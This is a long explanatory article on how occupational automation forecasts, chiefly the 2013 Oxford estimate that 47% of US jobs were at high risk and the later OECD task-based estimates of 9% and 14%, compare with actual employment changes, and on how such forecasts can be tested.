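# How well occupational automation forecasts have predicted employment, and what to tell teenagers

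## What automation forecasts claim and how they can be checked

Automation forecasts estimate how much of today's paid work machines could take over, usually with one figure per occupation. An earlier wave came in the 1950s and 1960s, when some observers argued that computers and industrial automation could lead to massive job losses. Congress held hearings and a presidential commission studied the question, but the issue faded as economic growth picked up and unemployment fell to 3.5%. Michael Handel recounts this history in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, the US government's agency for labour data) and traces the present wave to a successful demonstration of self-driving vehicles in 2005. The most famous figure from this wave is a 2013 Oxford estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Universities, governments and companies have published many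 more estimates since, and young people now encounter them in career advice.

### Jobs, occupations and tasks

The U.S. Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) sorts all paid work into 867 detailed occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* defines a job as the set of activities that one person performs, and an occupation as a group of similar jobs. For example, a staff nurse in a coronary care unit has a job, and her occupation is registered nurse, which also includes nurses whose daily work is quite different.

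A task is one unit of work within a job, such as checking an invoice. Researchers who study automation mostly take their task descriptions from O*NET, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It profiles more than 900 occupations and contains over 19,000 task statements.

Forecasters produce three kinds of numbers that look alike but measure different things. Automation risk is an estimate of whether machines could technically do a job. AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether it replaces the worker or helps her. An employment projection is an official estimate of how many people will work in each occupation in a future year, such as the ten-year projections that BLS publishes. Only the last of these estimates employment, so an occupation can have a very high automation risk or AI exposure and still grow.

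### Four claims in one headline

A forecast that machines will take some share of all jobs combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a machine could do a task, that a machine could do a whole job, that firms will use the machine, and that employment will fall by some amount by some date.

Whether a machine could do a task is a technical question that can be tested by building the system and trying it. But "automate" has several meanings. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, distinguishes full automation, where the technology performs the task, from partial automation, where it makes the worker faster, and deskilling, where it lets a less trained person do the work. Its review of the forecasting literature found that much of it does not carefully distinguish them. Software that halves the time a lawyer spends on a contract could therefore get the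 same score in a forecast as software that drafts the contract by itself.

A whole job is harder to automate than a single task, because a firm usually needs every task in the job. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a checklist on an assembly line, where a car with a well-welded chassis but no brakes is unfinished. Machines have rarely taken over an entire occupation. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) followed the 271 occupations of the 1950 US census to 2010 and attributed only one disappearance largely to automation, that of elevator operators. Others vanished because customers stopped wanting the service (boardinghouse keepers) or because a newer technology made the occupation obsolete (telegraph operators). Bessen expected this pattern to hold for another ten or twenty years because the AI of his day failed miserably at many things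 people do at work. The AI of 2026 fails at far fewer of them, so it is uncertain how well the historical record applies now.

Broad occupational categories can also inflate the number of jobs that appear to be at risk. Handel notes that some writers counted three million American drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, but that figure includes drivers who also sell. The narrower occupation of heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers had 1.7 million jobs, and some of those people drive cement mixers rather than travel long motorway routes.

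Whether firms will use a machine depends on money and rules as well as technology. In the standard economic model, a firm compares the cost of doing each task with a worker and with a machine, and chooses the cheaper one. Firms may therefore go years without buying a machine that works if wages are low or installation is expensive, and the law may require a human anyway. Exposure scores leave these factors out, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize them for measuring feasibility but not what determines how likely and how fast adoption is. Adoption takes time, and according to a 2026 analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, Census Bureau data showed that fewer than one US firm in five was using AI in any capacity.

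Most scores also don't come with a date. Surveys of AI researchers do give dates, but they tend to ask about technical ability. In a 2022 survey of 738 researchers that Epoch AI describes, the median answer was that machines could do all the tasks of a truck driver or a retail salesperson within ten years. The median estimate for the last occupations to become automatable was about eighty years, but neither estimate is a forecast of what employers will buy.

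To predict a fall in employment, a forecaster also has to estimate how many people firms will still want to hire. When technology saves labour, firms often give the same staff other work, as when software takes over document review and paralegals move to other tasks. Population growth increases demand for goods and services. New occupations appear, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no academic work that systematically tries to predict them. A forecaster who counts only the jobs machines may remove assumes, without arguing for it, that these losses will outweigh everything else. Handel argues that this is often a bad assumption.

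### How cheaper output can add jobs

The most important of the offsetting forces is the demand response. Automation makes a product cheaper, people buy more of it, and the extra sales keep or add jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make 100 units and earn $1,000 a week, so labour costs $10 a unit, and the firm sells at that price. A new technology lets each worker make 125 units, which cuts the labour cost to $8 a unit ($1,000 divided by 125), and competition pushes the price down to match. Whether the firm then keeps, adds or cuts jobs depends on how many more units customers buy at $8.

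| | Before | Sales rise 10% | Sales rise 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per worker per week | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Price per unit | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Units sold per week | 10,000 | 11,000 | 14,000 |
| Workers needed | 100 | 88 | 112 |

The same technology removes 12 jobs in one case and adds 12 in the other. Employment stays the same if sales rise 25%, which matches the rise in output per worker. A 25% productivity gain is realistic, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the gains from AI tools in field experiments at 15% to 30%.

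Bessen's general rule is that a 1% rise in productivity changes employment by roughly (*e* − 1)%, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment therefore grows if *e* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The rule follows because employment equals the quantity customers demand divided by output per worker, and under competition the price equals the wage divided by output per worker. The table implies elasticities of roughly 1.5 and 0.4.

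The price elasticity of demand for a product changes over time. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and the mills kept hiring. Bessen's rough estimates put the elasticity for cotton at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. His explanation is that when a product is expensive, most people cannot afford as much as they want, so a price cut raises sales a lot. Once most needs are met, further cuts raise sales very little.

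Growing demand adds jobs only if people still do part of the work. If a machine does the whole job, firms can meet the extra demand with more machines. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, expect cheaper tasks to raise demand for workers only where customers respond to price and technology does not easily replace the human share of the job. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market where AI applicants compete with people for positions. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with a demand elasticity of 1.5, which would add jobs under Bessen's rule, and still rose by 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4. These results depend on one model's assumptions, but they are a reason not to treat growing demand as enough to protect jobs.

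### The rank test and the size test

Once the forecast period has ended, two tests can compare a forecast with the realised employment change, which is the actual change in the number of people employed in each occupation. The rank test checks whether riskier occupations did worse than safer ones. The size test checks whether losses were as large as forecast. A forecast can pass one test and fail the other. In an invented example, total employment grows 9% over a decade, and riskier occupations grow more slowly than safer ones but still grow. A forecast of large job losses in the riskier occupations would pass the rank test and fail the size test.

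| Occupation | Forecast change | Realised change | Compared with total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | −40% | +2% | 7 points behind |
| Medium risk | −20% | +8% | 1 point behind |
| Low risk | 0% | +15% | 6 points ahead |

The forecaster ranked the three occupations correctly, so she passes the rank test. She fails the size test because her forecast for the high-risk occupation, which did not shrink at all, was off by 42 points. A student choosing between the three would have learned from her which was likelier to lag, but would have been misled about whether the high-risk job would still exist.

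Many published scores can be checked only with the rank test, because the size test needs an amount and a date. Even the rank test is hard to apply to AI exposure scores, because exposure includes tasks where AI helps the worker, so a high score could mean fewer jobs or more. The scores also rank occupations very differently, so one ranking passing the test is not evidence that the others would. When Epoch AI compared several AI-focused measures across individual occupations, the two that agreed most shared only 8% of their variation.

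Occupation size also matters in the rank test. If the test counts every occupation equally, the median US occupation, which had about 54,000 jobs in 2019, gets as much weight as retail salespersons, who numbered 4.4 million.

Readers can apply the size test by comparing a forecast with how fast occupations normally shrink. A fall of 25% a decade compounds to 44% over twenty years. Handel found that only about 15% of US occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and those occupations held 9% of all jobs in 1999. A forecast that the whole workforce will shrink at that pace could be right, but it is well outside recent experience and so needs strong evidence.

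### What would have happened anyway

Both tests need a baseline, an estimate of how employment would have changed without the technology. The simplest part of the baseline is population growth. Jobs in the 669 occupations that Handel could track consistently grew by 17% between 1999 and 2018, so an occupation with flat employment shrank relative to the rest. Overall job growth has also been slowing, from 10.5% in 1999–2009 to a projected 3.7% in 2019–29, as the working-age population grows more slowly. This accounts for part of the weak hiring in recent years.

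Earlier trends matter for the rank test. The number of telemarketers in the United States fell by 37% between 1999 and 2009, before the AI advances of the 2010s, and by 51% between 2008 and 2018. Ranking telemarketers as high-risk in 2013 was correct, but extending the earlier trend would have given the same result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics applies a similar standard to its own projections in *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, where they are supposed to beat a "naïve model" in which every occupation keeps its existing share of total employment.

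Recessions and recoveries can outweigh the effect of any technology on employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) blamed the 2007–09 recession for one set of projections that were too high. Its 2014–24 projections were too low, with average growth of 12.9% against a projected 6.5%. The *Occupational Projections Evaluation* from BLS attributes that gap to recovery from the recession and later from the pandemic. The pandemic distorted the 2020 data so much that BLS did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections.

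Such shocks are a problem for the rank test because they don't hit all occupations equally. Brookings lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as factors that may differ between occupations with high and low AI exposure. The effects of remote work are especially hard to separate from those of AI. Steele and Cruz cite a study of job postings and new hires in four countries that found a correlation of 0.7 between whether people can do a job from home and whether generative AI can do it. If the exposed jobs do worse, it is hard to tell whether remote work or AI is responsible.

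Changes to the government's list of occupations, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), also make forecasts harder to check. The list was revised in 2010 and again in 2018. If a revision moves 50,000 people from one title to another, the first occupation appears to lose those jobs even though nobody has lost one. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) checked its 2012–22 projections, it kept only the occupations whose codes matched one to one. For 2014–24, it mapped the old codes to the new ones so that it could include every occupation. Under the timetable in the BLS's *2028 SOC Revision*, agencies are due to start using the next list in 2028, which is within the period of every current forecast.

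### Fifty years of work, ten years of evidence

Someone aged 15 in 2026 will start work between 2030 and 2035 and may still be working in the 2070s. Most forecasts look ahead 10 to 20 years, and researchers have checked them over periods of 5 to 10 years. A ten-year forecast published in 2026 ends when this person is 25, perhaps a year or two into a first proper job, and a twenty-year forecast ends when they are 35, with some thirty years of work still to come.

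Bessen limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years for two reasons. Demand in markets that now respond strongly to lower prices, such as health care and financial services, may become saturated, as demand for cloth did. AI may also become able to replace people completely in many more occupations, and demand for the product would then no longer protect the jobs. Both could happen within one career. The American broadwoven textile industry employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011, after 53 years of better machines, saturated demand and, towards the end, foreign competition. Someone who is 15 in 2026 will be 68 after another 53 years.

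## The 2013 Oxford estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk

The 47% figure comes from a September 2013 working paper by Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies technology and work, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, both at Oxford. They used 70 yes-or-no judgements to give each of 702 US occupations a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was that machines could do the whole job. Other researchers soon applied the scores to Australia, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and elsewhere. In 2015 Frey and Osborne worked with the BBC on a web tool called "Will a robot take your job?", where people could look up how exposed their occupation was. The tool relied on the 2013 scores, according to a document submitted to the REF, the UK's assessment of university research.

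### Three things machines could not do

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) started from a theory about which tasks are hard for machines. Economists usually divided work into routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, and non-routine tasks, which don't. Computers had mainly taken over routine tasks. Frey and Osborne argued that this division no longer predicted what computers could do, because software can learn a task from data even if nobody can write rules for it. For example, in 2004 two economists wrote that no set of rules was likely to capture a left turn against oncoming traffic, but in October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

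Frey and Osborne concluded that, given enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task unless it ran into one of three "engineering bottlenecks". The first was perception and manipulation. Robots got lost in cluttered places such as homes, had trouble gripping irregular objects, and could not recover well after dropping something. The second was creative intelligence. A computer can easily produce something new, but people have to tell it what counts as good, and they disagree about that and struggle to put it into words. The third was social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others. Machines were poor at reading emotions in real time, and chat programs still failed to pass for human even in an annual contest held entirely by typing. Frey and Osborne thought occupations that depended on any of these abilities were unlikely to be automated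 in the next decade or two.

### From 70 judgements to 702 scores

To turn the theory into numbers, they and a group of machine learning researchers read O*NET job descriptions and gave a 1 or a 0 to the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, with plenty of data available, could do all of its tasks, allowing for some redesign to make the tasks simpler. The 37 occupations that got a 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers, loan officers and accountants, and the 33 that got a 0 included surgeons, lawyers, plumbers, clergy and childcare workers.

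Next they picked nine O*NET variables to stand for the bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | O*NET variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; working in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

For most of these, O*NET rates the level of ability a job needs. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is a low level, quickly packing oranges into crates is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

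Every occupation now had nine numbers, and 70 occupations also had a label. A classifier is a program that finds the pattern connecting numbers to labels and applies it to cases without a label. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, which gives similar probabilities to occupations with similar numbers. For each occupation, it calculates a value *f*, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A value of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a value of 2 gives 0.88 and a value of −2 gives 0.12. An occupation that resembles none of the 70 ends up near 0.5.

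To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations, had it score the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it averaged 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a simpler linear model. An average of 0.89 means that the classifier rated a randomly chosen occupation labelled automatable above one labelled not automatable about 89% of the time. That is a good result, but it only measures agreement with the researchers' own labels. If they were wrong about accountants, a program that repeated their mistake would do better on this check than one that corrected it.

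Finally they ran the classifier on all 702 occupations, including the original 70, hoping the general pattern would correct some bad labels. Seven of the 37 occupations labelled fully automatable ended up outside the high-risk group, including surveyors at 0.38 and bus drivers at 0.67. At the extremes, telemarketers scored 0.99 and recreational therapists 0.0028.

### How the cut-off produces 47%

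Occupations that scored 0.7 or more counted as high-risk, as did everyone who worked in them in 2010. These occupations accounted for 47% of US employment. The medium-risk group accounted for 19%, and the low-risk group, which scored below 0.3, for 33%.

The score is the probability that an occupation can be automated, so a score of 0.99 for telemarketers does not mean that 99% of their jobs will disappear. Because of the cut-off, the 47% includes all carpenters (0.72) but no delivery drivers (0.69). The researchers had nevertheless labelled delivery drivers fully automatable.

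The method provides no basis for choosing 0.7 over other cut-offs. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) recalculates the total with several cut-offs. Its figure at 0.7 is 48% instead of 47% because it uses 2010 employment data that leave out the self-employed.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of US workers above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 43% |
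| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

A headline of 31% or 64% would have had the same evidence behind it.

### What they said about timing and job losses

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which would end between 2023 and 2033. They also suggested reading the scores as a rough timeline. Most transport, office and factory jobs would be automated first, along with many in sales and services. Automation would then slow until engineers learned to automate creative and social tasks.

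Frey and Osborne can answer the objection that 47% of jobs have not disappeared, because they wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They said they had left out future wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance, and the possibility that workers who lose some tasks to a machine will spend the time on others. They also left out any new jobs that technology might create.

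The defence is partly fair, and critics often ignore it. But the same paper describes high-scoring occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which is a prediction about what will happen to workers. The text therefore gave readers some reason to take 47% as a forecast of job losses.

The defence also makes the estimate very hard to refute. If a score means only that machines could do a job at some unspecified date, an occupation that is still growing in 2026 may not have been automated yet. Frey and Osborne say that nobody can judge whether an occupation was automatable until someone has automated it. They also never estimated how many jobs would be lost, so only the rank test applies.

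### Problems with the labels

Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, think the estimate's problems begin with the 70 labels. Accountants and auditors got a 1, meaning automatable, although O*NET lists 17 tasks for them, including interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to a firm's operations. It is hard to see how anyone reading that list in 2013 could have thought machines could do all of it. The researchers also had to assume that data would be available, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland also suspect that technology experts tend to overrate what their technology can do.

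One of the bottlenecks even works backwards. If dexterity protects a job from automation, then high-risk jobs should need less of it. Frey and Osborne's own averages show the opposite:

| Average O*NET rating | Low-risk | Medium-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |

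Jobs that require more originality or social perceptiveness get lower predicted risk, as the theory implies. Dexterity doesn't have this effect, and Coelli and Borland trace this mainly to the labels. The Oxford researchers had labelled many manual jobs, such as sheet metal workers and sewing machine operators, as automatable, so the classifier learned to treat manual work as, if anything, a sign of risk. A true bottleneck should also prevent a job from being automated even when the rest of the work is easy to automate, and it is unclear whether the classifier could represent that.

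They also question the predicted slowdown between two waves of automation. That prediction rests on most scores being close to 0 or 1, with few in between. But a model of this type, trained on labels that are about half 1s and half 0s, tends to produce that pattern regardless of how technology develops.

The 47% estimate also counts every job in an automatable occupation as at high risk. People with the same job title do different things, and researchers who allowed for this got estimates of 9% and 14%.

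### Employment from 2013 to 2021

Coelli and Borland also tested how well the scores ranked occupations by comparing them with the change in employment in 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% and the others by 10.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The full range of scores predicted growth better than the high-risk label did. Occupations with a score near 0 grew by about 13% on average and those with a score near 1 by about 6.4%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Occupations with higher scores therefore tended to grow more slowly, as predicted, but the scores explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations.

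They then tested whether the scores added anything to what economists already knew by including the older division of jobs into routine and non-routine, manual and cognitive. The gap between the lowest and highest scores shrank from 6.6 points to 2.7, and chance could easily explain what was left. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by only about 1% in five years, while the other three categories had grown by 11% to 12%. About 81% of workers in routine office and sales jobs were in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group, compared with 12% of managers, professionals and technicians. Most of what the scores got right was that clerical work would do badly, which the older method also predicted. The older method was a weak guide too, explaining only about 8% of the variation.

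Some individual scores were badly wrong. Personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with daily life, scored 0.74. Their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018.

There is a European check too, though it covers only Ireland. Cedefop's *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* (2020), a report from the EU's agency for vocational training, skips the classifier and tests the 70 hand labels directly. The researchers matched the labels to broad occupational groups in the Irish labour force survey. Groups labelled automatable shrank by 2% on average between 2013 and 2018, and almost 40% of them grew. They still did worse than the groups labelled safe. (The report's back cover garbles this and says that the automatable occupations themselves grew by almost 40%.)

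The matching was rough. For instance, the label for sheet metal workers was used for everyone in metal and machinery trades. The researchers also describe their measure as each group's share of Irish employment, and a group can lose share while gaining workers. The result suggests only that nothing dramatic had happened to these groups after five years.

*Oops*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that is generally enthusiastic about automation, compares the risk scores with US job growth from 2013 to the end of 2021. Occupations with higher scores tended to grow more slowly, but the correlation was 0.26, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation in job growth between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, rated among the riskiest, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, rated the safest, shrank by 8.9%.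 The correlation is better evidence than these two cases because it uses all the occupations, and it suggests that the ranking was weak but better than none.

ITIF is less careful about what it is testing, describing the 47% as jobs that technology would probably eliminate within 20 years, a reading Frey and Osborne disclaim. Its argument about productivity is more useful. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should have risen quickly, but it grew slowly throughout those years. That suggests firms had not yet automated much, whatever machines were able to do.

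### The Chicago Fed's check, 2019 to 2024

The most recent test is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in July. It compares the 2013 scores with changes in employment and pay between 2019 and 2024. It also uses a newer "AI applicability" score, which rates how much of an occupation's work Microsoft's Copilot chatbot can help with or do. The medians and counts of shrinking occupations below come from the paper's occupation-by-occupation figures.

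| 2013 risk group | Occupations | Average change in jobs | Median change in jobs | Occupations that shrank | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 | +26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 | +21% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 | +22% |

Low-risk occupations did better than the rest, as the ranking implied. But moderate-risk occupations lost more jobs than high-risk ones, and half of the low-risk occupations shrank.

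Small occupations can shift these averages a lot because Broady and colleagues counted every occupation equally. Prosthodontists, a small dental speciality that grew by 55%, count as much as customer service representatives, one of the largest occupations in the country, which shrank by 7%. Fashion and other models, a tiny occupation, grew by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average falls from about −3% to about −6%, level with the moderate-risk group. Models' pay also rose by 124%, and without them the average pay rise in the high-risk group is 23%, close to that of the other two groups. Broady and colleagues warn that models may distort the pay figure.

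The choice of occupations is a bigger problem. The Copilot researchers listed only the 40 occupations with the highest AI applicability and the 40 with the lowest, and Broady and colleagues could match 70 of these to a 2013 score. The low group includes dredge operators, embalmers and bridge tenders, and the high group includes writers, telemarketers and historians. Cashiers, nurses, accountants and lorry drivers are missing, as is most of the American workforce, so we can learn little from the results about the other 632 occupations scored in 2013. The pandemic also falls in the middle of the period, and Broady and colleagues don't claim that automation or AI caused any of the changes.

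Telemarketing is the clearest success for the 2013 scores. It scored 0.99 and lost 51% of its jobs in five years. Selling by phone involves persuasion, which Frey and Osborne considered a bottleneck to automation, but they argued that telemarketing needs little social intelligence compared with other sales work. They also pointed to a company whose speech recognition system cost 60% to 80% less than an outsourced call centre.

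Telemarketing employment fell by about 7% a year between 2008 and 2018 and by about 13% a year between 2019 and 2024, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted the later decline but underestimated its speed. Between 2019 and 2024, employment also fell by 47% among switchboard operators, who scored 0.96, and by 33% among proofreaders, who scored 0.84.

The scores did worst on work with machines and vehicles. The 2013 paper called forklifts "imminently automatable" and gave industrial truck and tractor operators, who include forklift drivers, a score of 0.93, but their employment grew by 28%. Employment of computer-controlled machine tool operators, who scored 0.86, grew by 17%. In roofing, the results ran opposite to the ranking. Employment grew by 5% for roofers, who scored 0.90, and fell by 42% for their helpers, who scored 0.72.

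When Broady and colleagues sorted occupations by AI applicability instead, total employment in 38 occupations with high scores rose by 4.05%, or 335,800 jobs, to about 8.6 million. In 35 occupations with low scores, it fell by 1.3%, to 3.9 million. Pay rose by 21.7% in the high-scoring occupations and by 25% in the low-scoring ones. These are totals, so large occupations count for more here than in the risk table.

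The paper suggests that generative AI may have helped these workers more than it replaced them in its first years. That is possible, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most of the period comes before firms could have used it much. In 2024, the last year of data, the order reversed: employment slipped in high-scoring occupations and grew by 2.4% in low-scoring ones, though one year is too little to show a trend.

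### How generative AI overturned two of the bottlenecks

The 2013 Frey and Osborne scores made creative and social jobs look very safe. Writers and authors scored 0.038, editors 0.055, and application software developers 0.042. The software developers' score seems inconsistent with the paper's own statement that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable". The classifier had only the nine variables, and it placed software developers with the safe jobs because they need originality.

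*The Future of Employment* treated creativity as a bottleneck to automation because nobody could state clearly enough what makes a work good. Generative AI got around this because developers trained models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models learned the patterns from examples without anyone having to write down what makes a joke funny. This fits the paper's wider claim that machines can learn almost anything with enough data, though the paper treated creative work as an exception.

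Frey and Osborne gave making a subtle joke as an example of creative work that is hard to automate. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model by then, as funny as, or funnier than, jokes written by people. Programming has changed even more. Spotify said in February 2026 that, thanks to AI, its best developers had not written any code themselves since December.

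Computers have also overcome the social bottleneck, at least in writing. In 2013, chat programs could not pass for human in typed conversation. In a 2025 study from the University of Geneva, several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. But doing well on a written test is different from comforting a patient, and in another study ChatGPT's answers to medical questions were more neutral than people's and offered less hope. Caring for people also often involves physical work, such as lifting and washing them.

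Robots have improved too. Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, can now recover after dropping an object, one of the weaknesses named in the 2013 paper. But progress on creative and social tasks has done the most to make the old ranking inaccurate. Of the 16 low-risk occupations in the Chicago Fed sample, 12 come from the top of the AI applicability list, including writers, editors, mathematicians and public relations specialists. These 12 grew by about 2% on average between 2019 and 2024, although eight of them shrank. The other four (ship engineers, oral surgeons, prosthodontists and supervisors of firefighters) all grew, by 27% on average. This compares very few occupations, some of them tiny, but the result is what we would expect if creative and social skills no longer protect a job as they once did.

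### What Frey and Osborne wrote ten years later

Frey and Osborne do not accept that their bottlenecks have been overcome. They returned to the question in *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal*, due to appear in the Brown Journal of World Affairs in January 2024. In a summary by the Oxford Martin School, the research centre where both work, they say that generative AI has widened the range of work machines can do, but that the bottlenecks will continue to limit automation "in the absence of major breakthroughs". In a comment published by the University of Oxford, they predicted that many jobs would be automated, but "not because of the latest wave of Generative AI".

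They argued that because language models invent facts, most firms will keep a person to check the output. They also expected companies to avoid using the models where mistakes are costly or irreversible, and to start with lower-stakes work such as customer service or warehouses. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology is suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs", because it is hard to say what to ask for if you want something entirely new. Frey and Osborne still expected creative workers to face more competition and lower pay, because AI can turn a poor writer into an average one.

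These arguments describe the models of 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. The condition about major breakthroughs looks weakest for work that people do on a computer. The point about costly mistakes may last longer, because it concerns how much risk firms will accept as well as what a model can do.

Part of the reappraisal also conflicts with some of the 2013 scores. Frey now says that if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially automate it, while work that depends on being there in person and on long-standing relationships is safer. Writers, editors and software developers can do most of their work from home, but the 2013 list put them all in the low-risk group, with scores of 0.13 or less.

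## Scoring tasks instead of occupations: the estimates of 9% and 14%

Frey and Osborne reached their 47% estimate by giving everyone in an occupation the same score. Two later studies for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, started from the same expert judgements but scored individual workers by the tasks they did. The 2016 study put 9% of US jobs at high risk, and the 2018 study put 14% of jobs at high risk across 32 countries.

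Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a score of 0.9. The occupation-based method counts all 100 as high-risk, because 0.9 is above the cut-off of 0.7. A task-based method scores each worker separately. If only 20 have task lists that score above 0.7, it counts 20.

### How Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn got 9%

The nine variables behind the 2013 scores came from O*NET, which has one profile per occupation. In the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), individual workers reported how often they gave presentations, used a spreadsheet, filled in forms or did long stretches of physical work. Two accountants can therefore have quite different task lists.

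Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used these answers to re-estimate the 2013 scores person by person. They began by matching each American in the survey to the score for his or her occupation. The data listed only broad occupational groups, so each person matched several of the 702 scores. To choose between them, the researchers repeated two steps:

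1. They fitted a model that predicted the score from a person's tasks and other characteristics, keeping every prediction between 0 and 1.
2. They compared the prediction with the person's possible scores and gave more weight to the closer ones. If the possible scores were 0.9 and 0.2 and the model predicted 0.3, the 0.2 would count for more in the next round.

They stopped when the weights no longer changed, and the final prediction became that person's risk. Only 9% of American workers had a risk of 0.7 or above. Predicted risk was lower in jobs that involved cooperating with colleagues or influencing people, and in jobs that required a high level of education. It was higher in jobs that involved selling, exchanging information or using fingers and hands. The result for fingers and hands repeats the odd result for dexterity in the 2013 scores, as expected, since the model was trained on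 those scores.

The researchers then applied the American model to 20 other countries, assuming that people with the same tasks face the same risk everywhere. The average was again 9%, with a range from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. Earlier studies had transferred the 2013 scores to European occupations and got 59% for Germany and 54% for Austria.

Arntz and colleagues illustrate their argument with two occupations. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks scored 0.98 in 2013, but only 24% of them do their job without either group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespersons scored 0.92, and only 4% of them work that way. Bookkeepers therefore differ in how much they work with other people, while nearly all salespersons do so. If contact with people protects a job, the 2013 score was too high for nearly all salespersons. It is unclear how much protection contact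 gives, though, since customers can buy online without talking to a salesperson.

### How Nedelkoska and Quintini got 14%

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, tried to stay closer to the original Oxford method. According to conference slides with the same title (Quintini, 2019), they built their model on the Canadian part of the survey, where detailed occupation codes let them identify the occupations the Oxford experts had labelled without choosing between several possible matches. They picked survey questions that came close to the three bottlenecks, linked the answers to the labels, and used the model to predict the risk of individual jobs in the other countries.

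According to the slides, the method may overestimate risk at the low end. One likely reason is that the survey covers advising, persuading and negotiating but has little on caring for people, which was one of the nine Oxford variables. The method would then give too little weight to the part of a nurse's or care worker's job that is hardest to automate.

On average, 14% of jobs had a risk above 70%. The share ranged from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in Slovakia, and an OECD chapter by Hyee gives the US figure as 10%. Another 32% of jobs had a risk between 50% and 70%. The OECD describes these as likely to face significant change, which goes beyond what the model measured. The experts had judged whether machines could do whole occupations, so a score of 0.6 means that a job looks somewhat more like the occupations labelled automatable than like the others, not that 60% of the job will change.

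Quintini reports that young people face the highest risk, because student jobs and entry-level positions are among the most automatable, and that older workers face the next highest. For a teenager, this applies more to her weekend job and first entry-level position than to the occupation she will hold at 40. Risk also fell steadily as pay and education rose.

The OECD's 14%, like Oxford's 47%, is an estimate of what machines could do, with no date attached. But news coverage often treated the lower number as a forecast of fewer job losses. For example, IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) opens by saying that fewer people are likely to lose their jobs.

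### Disagreements about facts

Frey and Osborne replied to both studies in April 2018, and researchers can check some of their objections. One, in *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018), is that people with the same job title differ little, because a taxi driver or a cashier does essentially the same job everywhere. They doubt that differences among truck drivers, or within any other occupation, could explain the gap between 14% and 47%. They also complained that the OECD researchers had not shown how risk varied within each occupation, and asked for those figures.

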